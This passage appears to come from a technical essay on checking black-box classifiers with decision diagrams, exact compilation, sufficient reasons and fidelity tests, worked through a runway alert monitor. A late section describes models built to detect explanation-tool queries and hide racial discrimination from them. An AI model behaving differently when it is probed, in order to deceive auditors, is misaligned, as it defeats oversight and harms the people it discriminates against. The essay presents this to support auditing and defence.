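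Robustness, the number of changes needed to alter a label, can differ greatly between models with similar accuracy. The two networks for 1s and 2s were right on 98.18% and 96.93% of test images. Averaged over all possible images, it takes 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's label but only 3.62 to alter the second's. However, most possible images are random noise, and on the test images the averages are much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61. Even when robustness is computed exactly, someone still has to choose a relevant distribution of images to average over.

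Exact counts can also expose errors in approximate ones. Zhang and colleagues compared their exact tool with NPAQ, which estimates how many images in a region get the wrong label. NPAQ's estimates should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time, but only 89 of 115 (77%) were. In one set of tests, NPAQ estimated an average of 875 misclassified images per region, while the exact average was 1,806. The exact tool was also 5 to 1,340 times faster.

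### Exact Shapley scores

A Shapley score measures how much one answer contributed to a label. It is the average change in the expected label when that answer is revealed, with the answers revealed in random order. Suppose the neuron gives "alert" on an early morning without dark cloud, with the plane starting more than 0.5 metres out. If all inputs are equally likely, the average label is 1/2, counting an alert as 1. Early morning and the distant start each score +1/3, and the absence of dark cloud scores −1/6. Together, the scores account for the increase from 1/2 to 1.

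With many features, there are too many combinations to calculate the scores this way. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, compiled a network with 13 yes/no inputs and 13 hidden neurons that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. Compilation took 1.3 hours and produced a circuit with 18,671 nodes. Calculating all the scores for 100 districts then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours on the network itself. At these speeds, compiling first saves time overall after about 17 districts.

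The example is small enough that the long compilation of the network's internals was unnecessary, though. Thirteen yes/no inputs have only 8,192 combinations, so a program could query the network on all of them and merge the resulting table into an exact diagram. A BDD over 13 variables never needs more than 1,277 question nodes. At about three circuit nodes per question, that is roughly 3,800 circuit nodes, far fewer than 18,671. The comparison still shows how much faster the calculation is on a circuit.

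The scores also give equal weight to all 8,192 combinations. Five of the inputs encode the district's location relative to the sea, and exactly one of them should be "yes". Only 5 of their 32 combinations meet this condition, so 84% of the weight goes to districts that can't exist. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features. The scores are exact for that distribution but may be misleading about real houses.

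### Why large networks don't fit

Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses the diagram to count quickly how many inputs the classifier labels positive. If each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 has a plus or minus sign in front of it, three of the eight possible sums are positive, three are negative and two are zero, because 3 = 1 + 2. With 1, 2 and 4, no sum is zero and exactly half are positive. Counting the positive sums therefore shows whether the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal totals, which is a hard problem for long lists of large numbers. A naive Bayes classifier can represent these sums, so if compilation were always fast, this problem would be easy.

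Converting the inputs to yes/no values is another obstacle. A greyscale picture of 100 × 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels needs 80,000 yes/no inputs, over 300 times as many as the 2020 digit network of Shi and colleagues. That network still appears to be among the largest compiled over all its inputs. These methods cannot compile the aeroplane's camera network, although its monitor has only three inputs.

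Engineers could train a simpler network with yes/no signals, but it would be a different model. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) notes that a binary network needs considerably more neurons to reach acceptable accuracy, and extra neurons make compilation harder. Zhang and colleagues note that a network with rounded numbers may lose properties that the original had. Coarse inputs also lose information. Bertossi and León reduced a district's median income to "above average" or "below average", so their network can't distinguish a fairly rich district from a very rich one. The circuit copies this network perfectly, but the network itself has already lost the kind of information that a surrogate loses when its predicates are coarse.

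For a single question, giving the network and the question to a SAT solver is often better than compiling. Shi and colleagues consider solvers inherently more scalable for questions such as whether a few changes can alter one label. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* also uses a solver to find sufficient reasons. Compilation is worthwhile when people have many questions about the same model or need exact counts.

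### Checking a small diagram against an exact one

A program can also use an exact diagram to test a readable surrogate. It combines the two into a third diagram that marks every input on which they disagree. If both are BDDs with the same variable order, the third diagram's size is at most roughly the product of their sizes, so the test is practical when the surrogate is small.

Suppose someone summarises the neuron with the rule "alert in the early morning". The combined diagram shows two cases where the rule and the neuron disagree. The rule gives an extra alert in the early morning when there is no dark cloud and the plane starts close to the centreline. It misses an alert later in the day when there is dark cloud and the plane starts further out. With the probabilities used above, these cases make up 7.6% and 0.9% of runs respectively, so fidelity is exactly 91.5%. The neuron alerts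 in 3.3% of runs and the rule agrees with those alerts in 2.4% of runs, so recall is 73%.

The runway monitor is simple enough for this check, even without a compiler. If each question has two answers, a tree with about 800 nodes has about 400 paths that end in a label, and each path corresponds to a set of ranges for time, cloud and position. The three-question diagram divides time and position into 12 cells, so a program would compare at most about 5,000 combinations. An assessor would then have a complete list of the conditions in which the diagram and the monitor disagree, instead of an estimate from 333 samples.

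## Reading the diagram and testing whether to rely on it

The runway diagram that tests time of day first gives "no alert" to a plane that starts 0.3 metres from the centreline in the morning. The plane's route through the diagram contains two results, "morning" and "under 0.5 m". The diagram gives "no alert" to every start under 0.5 metres, whatever the time of day, but a pilot who reads this route might think that the same start would bring an alert in the afternoon.

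### The route and the reason

The position alone is a sufficient reason for this label, meaning a minimal set of facts that guarantees it. In the time-first tree, 9 of the 12 routes include an unnecessary time question, because the label depends on time only for starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. If position comes first, no route has an unnecessary question. Reordering the questions can change the routes but not the sufficient reasons, which depend only on the labels.

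*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding a sufficient reason in any decision tree or diagram. The method starts with all the facts about a case fixed and tries to free them one at a time.

1. Free one fact, so that it can take any value.
2. Walk through the diagram from the top. At a question about a fixed fact, follow the case's own answer. At a question about a freed fact, follow every answer.
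3. If the walk reaches only the case's own label, leave the fact free. If it reaches another label, fix the fact again.
4. Repeat this for each remaining fact. The facts that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

Each fact needs only one attempt, because freeing more facts can only add routes. A fact that had to stay fixed early on therefore still has to be fixed at the end. The table shows the method applied to three starts.

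| Start | Label | Can the time vary? | Can the position vary? | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning, 0.3 m | no alert | yes | no | under 0.5 m |
| afternoon, 1 m | alert | no | no | afternoon, 0.5 to 2.5 m |
| afternoon, 3 m | alert | yes | no | 2.5 to 3.5 m |

The last two reasons are narrower than they need to be. The plane in the second row would also get an alert at night, or if it started further out. Darwiche describes general sufficient reasons, which list all the answers that would have led to the same decision. A program can find one by adding answers to each remaining fact and repeating the walk. The second reason then becomes "outside the morning and at least 0.5 m out", and the third becomes "at least 2.5 m out". Pilots would probably find these versions more useful for planning.

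A case can have several sufficient reasons. In one of Darwiche's examples, a classifier labels a patient as having a disease. Her diabetes and weight are enough for this label, and so are her diabetes and blood type. Which reason the method returns depends on the order in which it frees the facts, so it should first try to free those that the reader can't check or doesn't care about. It doesn't always find the shortest reason, which is a much harder problem. But listing all the reasons is often practical. The largest BDD that Huang and colleagues tested had 284 nodes. Its cases had an average of four sufficient reasons and seven minimal sets of facts whose change could alter the label. Listing them all never took more than 0.074 seconds per case.

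Splitting a quantity into several yes/no questions can leave redundant conditions in an explanation. The runway BDD in the first section asks separately whether the plane starts within 2.5 metres and within 0.5 metres. For the afternoon start at 3 metres, if the method frees the time first, it keeps both "not within 2.5 m" and "not within 0.5 m", although the first implies the second. It keeps both because the walk follows a route for an impossible position, within 0.5 metres but not within 2.5. Huang and colleagues warn that a program must treat such related questions as a group.

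### Redundant routes in published trees

Unnecessary questions are common even in trees that people designed to be simple. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) identifies an unnecessary question in a textbook tree with only two questions and three routes. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines published trees from programs that search for the best small tree. Between 55% and 75% of the routes contained at least one unnecessary feature, and one route tested five features when two were enough. For some trees learned from more complex data, the unnecessary features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

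Better tree learning can't always prevent this. Suppose a monitor raises an alert if any of nine sensors reports a fault. Any tree for this rule has a route that tests all nine sensors and finds a fault only in the last. That fault alone is a sufficient reason for the alert, so the other eight results are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues prove this for trees with any number of features. Merging nodes doesn't help, because a diagram must also test all nine sensors before ruling out an alert.

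The reason for a particular case can also be shorter than any reason built from the answers on its route. In the earlier example, the distance limit is 2.5 metres in good light and 0.5 metres in bad light. A plane that starts at 0.3 metres on a morning without dark cloud follows the route "morning, no dark cloud, within 2.5 m". All three answers on that route are necessary, because some planes within 2.5 metres would get an alert in bad light. But this plane gets "no alert" in any light, so "within 0.5 m" is a sufficient reason by itself. A pilot asking about one departure would want this shorter reason. Izza and colleagues distinguish between explaining a particular case and explaining a route, and prefer to explain the route because the result applies to every case that follows it.

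### Conditions that every case must meet

A global necessary reason is a condition that every input with a given label meets. In the runway diagram, every "no alert" start is within 2.5 metres, and every "alert" start is at least 0.5 metres out. An operator can use the first condition without knowing the time of departure, because the diagram gives an alert for every plane that starts more than 2.5 metres out.

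Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study such conditions for classifiers with yes/no features. They allow only lists of equalities and inequalities joined by "and", because unrestricted "or" could make a condition a copy of the whole classifier. A program can find the most informative conditions quickly for BDDs, but for neural networks with several layers, even checking one proposed condition is hard in the worst case. The conditions can also reveal bias, for example if being male is necessary for getting a loan.

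### Whether a reason holds for the black box

These reasons are certain to hold only for the diagram. The monitor also takes cloud type as an input, and it might raise an alert at 0.3 metres under dark cloud. High overall fidelity doesn't rule this out. If a reason covers less than 10% of inputs, a diagram with 90% fidelity could disagree with the monitor on every input that reason covers.

An engineer can test a reason by holding its facts fixed, varying everything else and querying the monitor. For "under 0.5 m", there are 18 combinations of time range and cloud type, so testing each ten times would take 180 queries. A single alert would show that the reason isn't sufficient for the monitor and indicate the missing condition. Necessary reasons can be tested the same way. If the monitor gives "no alert" to even one plane that starts more than 2.5 metres out, starting within 2.5 metres is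 not necessary.

### Testing by region

Before relying on the whole diagram, an engineer should measure its fidelity on new queries, separately for different conditions. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents a tool that does part of this by displaying a surrogate tree with the fidelity at each node.

However, the tree's questions define these regions, so they can hide errors that depend on a feature the tree doesn't test. Suppose the six types of cloud are equally common, and the runway diagram always matches the monitor under five of them but only 40% of the time under dark cloud. Overall fidelity is then 90%. If the types of cloud are equally common on every route, comparing routes won't reveal the cause of the errors. The engineer should also group the queries by the features that the diagram doesn't test.

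### Searching for disagreements

The next step is to look for errors, starting near the diagram's thresholds. Suppose that at 9 am under a clear sky, the monitor gives "no alert" at 0.5 metres and "alert" at 3.5 metres. The engineer can query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Nine queries locate the change to within a centimetre. If the label changes at 2.1 metres, the diagram misses every alert between 2.1 and 2.5 metres in these conditions. This search finds only one change, so it helps to query a few evenly spaced positions first to check for others.

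The engineer searches separately for missed alerts by drawing random inputs that the diagram labels "no alert" and sending them to the monitor. If the monitor would raise an alert on 0.5% of such inputs, 598 queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%, the engineer needs 2,995 queries without an alert. After finding a missed alert, the engineer can change one input value at a time to see how far the problem extends.

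The runway monitor is simple enough for a nearly complete search. There are about 1.4 million combinations of every minute of the day, six types of cloud, and positions every 10 centimetres from 8 metres left to 8 metres right. A program could query an 800-node tree on all of them very quickly. The grid can still miss an alert that occurs only between two neighbouring points, but it would leave few large surprises. Such a search isn't practical for a black box with dozens of inputs, or for one that takes a second to answer.

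### Rebuilding the diagram on new samples

A diagram may describe the sample it came from better than the black box. With more samples, Torfah and colleagues found fewer Pareto-optimal points for all three black boxes. The loan network, for example, had four instead of seven. The set of diagrams to choose from therefore depends on the sample. These counts don't show whether the remaining diagrams contained the same questions as before. They also don't separate the effect of more data from that of different data. Separating the two would require several samples of the same size.

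With few samples, luck can decide which of two diagrams scores higher. Suppose two equally simple diagrams disagree on 10% of inputs, and one has a true fidelity one percentage point higher than the other. The worse diagram gets the higher score about a quarter of the time on 333 samples, but only about 3% of the time on 3,330.

An engineer could draw 20 new samples, repeat the search on each, and choose a diagram by the same rule every time. The engineer should compare the diagrams' labels rather than their layouts, because diagrams that look different can give identical labels, as the time-first and position-first runway diagrams do. For the runway predicates, a program can compare two diagrams on all 72 cells. If most of the 20 diagrams agree on a cell, its label probably doesn't depend on which sample was drawn. The diagrams could still all be wrong about the monitor in that cell, for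 instance because the class contains no better diagram.

### Diagrams with equal scores

Even with a fixed sample, the search keeps only one of the diagrams that tie for the best score, and the choice can matter. Suppose 20 samples are afternoon starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, and the monitor raises an alert on half of them. The runway diagram labels all 20 "alert", so it gives ten extra alerts. A second diagram has the same questions but labels these starts "no alert", so it misses ten alerts. Both diagrams have the same fidelity and explainability score, so the search could return either.

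For a safety monitor, the first is usually better. Giving each sample with an alert a weight of 1.001 instead of 1 makes the search favor it. With 333 samples, the extra weight totals at most 0.333, so it can break ties but never outweigh a whole match. The much larger weights discussed earlier are meant to reduce missed alerts even if fidelity falls.

To see the other diagrams, the engineer can fix both scores, add a constraint that requires a different label in at least one cell, and run the solver again. The engineer repeats this, adding a constraint for each new diagram, until the solver proves that there are no more. Cells where the diagrams disagree are good places for extra queries. If the tie remains, the printed diagram could mark those cells as uncertain instead of showing whichever label the solver happened to return.

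### What readers understand

People may still be unable to use a diagram that passes these tests. Most methods in this field measure simplicity by counting nodes or facts. Izza et al. and Huang et al. explicitly equate interpretability with short explanations. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it needs testing on readers.

Di Castro and Bertini tried their tool on five people aged 25 to 35 with extensive experience in machine learning. All five read the rules correctly when they answered questions about a small surrogate tree for iris flowers. They then explored a model trained on credit data. Two spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how the features affected the labels. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that experts can use the tool but not that a tree works better than another format. Di Castro and Bertini call their work very preliminary and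 want to compare the tree with a table and a written list of rules.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011). Participants solved problems using decision tables, yes/no trees or one of two kinds of rules. Those using tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently, and most participants found tables the easiest to use. This suggests printing the runway rule as a table, like the one in the first section, next to the diagram or instead of it. The advantage may not last with more features, because a full table needs a cell for every combination of feature values.

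*What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in which 69 people answered 98 questions. How deep into the tree a person had to look to answer a question affected its difficulty most. This supports judging a diagram by how many of its questions a reader must answer, and by that measure the runway diagram that starts with position is better.

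A readable explanation may not help people predict what the model will do. In the harm-classifier study by Gajcin and colleagues, participants did little better than guessing with either kind of explanation.

There appears to be no published experiment on whether shared nodes help or hinder readers. They might do either, depending on the task. A shared node makes equal treatment obvious, but someone working backwards from an alert has to follow several incoming lines, which may cross. A fair experiment would show people the same rule as a tree, a diagram with shared nodes and a table, then ask them to classify cases, list the conditions for an alert, and say whether two conditions get the same treatment. It would need about 200 independent answers per format to reliably detect a rise from 80% to 90% correct. Until someone runs such a test, the main argument for sharing nodes is that it saves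 space.

### Should there be a surrogate at all?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) objects to explaining black boxes with surrogate models at all. A surrogate that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell which explanations to trust. The surrogate may also use different features from the black box. A surrogate that matched perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin argues that for data with meaningful features, a readable model can often be as accurate as a black box, so people should use one from the start.

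One of the surrogate trees that Di Castro and Bertini built needed 353 nodes to match a model of credit data on every sample. Limiting its depth reduced it to 111 nodes, which is still a lot to read, and lowered its fidelity to 94%.

The objection is strong for the runway monitor. It has only three inputs, all meaningful, and the simulator can supply more training data. An engineer could train a small diagram directly on whether the plane stays near the centreline, then compare it with the 800-node monitor on new runs. If the small diagram did as well, there would be little reason to keep the monitor and explain it.

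That option isn't always available. An assessor or a customer may have to judge a model that belongs to another company, and replacing an approved component can be slow and expensive. Someone who can only query the model can still use the tests above to check where the surrogate disagrees with it. Reporting those disagreements answers part of Rudin's objection but doesn't remove the errors.

A surrogate can help find faults even when it is too inaccurate to rely on. If a diagram seems to show that the monitor raises alerts on clear afternoons, an engineer can check this with a few direct queries and will lose only a little time if the lead is false. It is much riskier to conclude that the monitor has no fault when the diagram contains no suspicious question, because the diagram may leave a fault out.

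A readable model can also be hard to explain. Izza and colleagues found their redundant routes in the kind of small tree that Rudin recommends. Someone who adopts such a tree may still need a program to work out which answers on a route mattered. Those reasons are exact, though, because the tree is the model in use.

### Black boxes that behave differently when queried

Measuring disagreement works only if the black box behaves the same way on the queries as it does in use. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how this condition can fail in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which attacks two popular tools for explaining single decisions. Both tools query a model on artificial variations of a real input, many of which look unlike real data. The researchers built classifiers that detected these artificial inputs and used a harmless feature to classify them, while discriminating by a feature such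 as race on realistic inputs, so the explanations could hide the discrimination.

The same trick could work against a decision diagram. Suppose a lender's model refuses every real-looking application from a group that makes up 20% of applicants, and decides all other applications by an income rule that approves half of every group. An engineer queries the model on random combinations of features, of which 2% look real. A diagram of the income rule is wrong on only 0.2% of these queries, so 333 queries have about an even chance of showing no disagreement. On real applications, the same diagram is wrong for half of the group.

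This differs from the manipulation that Wilhelm and Zweig studied, in which the operator pushes an awkward question far down the surrogate tree. A larger diagram could reveal that question, but it wouldn't help against misleading answers. The best defence is to also compare the diagram's output on recorded inputs from real use with the labels the model gave at the time. Torfah and colleagues query only random inputs, so their method is exposed to this problem.

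It can also happen without any bad intent. A model's outputs on unrealistic inputs may be almost arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing similar. If most of the queries are unrealistic, a search for the best diagram will mostly fit those outputs.

An explanation with high fidelity can still mislead people into trusting a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, showed people explanations that replaced the sensitive features a model used with correlated ones. These explanations increased participants' trust in a model they would otherwise have considered untrustworthy. If a feature must not affect the label, an assessor should therefore test directly whether it does, even if the feature doesn't appear in the diagram.

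### Using the diagram as the monitor

If a diagram passes its tests, the operator might install it in place of the original monitor. The crew would then read the same rule that the system runs, and every sufficient reason would be exact. The runway diagram would also need no information about cloud, so one fewer input could fail.

The replacement changes the outcome only where the diagram and the monitor disagree.

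| Monitor | Diagram | Camera system | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| alert | no alert | fails | a new missed alert |
| alert | no alert | works | one unnecessary alert fewer |
| no alert | alert | fails | one missed alert fewer |
| no alert | alert | works | a new unnecessary alert |

The engineer should rule out the first row before anything else. To do this, the engineer can collect inputs on which only the monitor gives an alert and run them in the simulator. Morning starts under dark stratus cloud should come first, since the camera system did badly at 8 am in those conditions and the diagram ignores cloud. If the camera system fails in these runs, the diagram needs a question about cloud or a stricter limit in the morning.

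If it doesn't fail, the engineer can move on to a random sample. Suppose 5% of all runs are of this kind. If the camera works in all 2,995 runs simulated from this group, the engineer can be 95% confident that new missed alerts make up less than 0.005% of all runs. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs, so a test of this size is realistic. But it shows only that the diagram is hardly worse than the monitor. Failures that neither catches don't appear in the table, and to find those the engineer has to simulate a sample of all the runs that the diagram labels "no alert".

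The diagram's inputs must also be available on a real aeroplane. The simulator supplies the exact starting position, but the aeroplane has to measure it. If the measurement came from the camera network, the diagram would rely on the component it is supposed to check. A separate position sensor avoids this, but the diagram's limits have to allow for the sensor's error. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the limits of 0.5 and 2.5 metres should be lowered to 0.2 and 2.2 metres to avoid missing alerts.

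Torfah, Xie and colleagues later started from these practical requirements in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022). An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a component is safe to use. Their method learns a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain, using a sequence of observations the system can make while it runs. The method also searches for runs on which the monitor is wrong and uses them to improve it. They tried this on a self-driving example. The monitor learns from the system's own behaviour, so it doesn't inherit an existing monitor's mistakes as a diagram of that monitor would. It can also respond to changes during a run, whereas the runway diagram makes one forecast at the start.

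An operator who isn't ready to replace the monitor can run it alongside the diagram and raise an alert if either one does. This keeps all of the monitor's alerts but adds all of the diagram's extra ones. To avoid the extra alerts, the operator can base alerts on the monitor alone and show the diagram's reason only when the two labels agree. When they disagree, the display can show the crew a message that no simple reason is available, and the system can save the case for the engineer.
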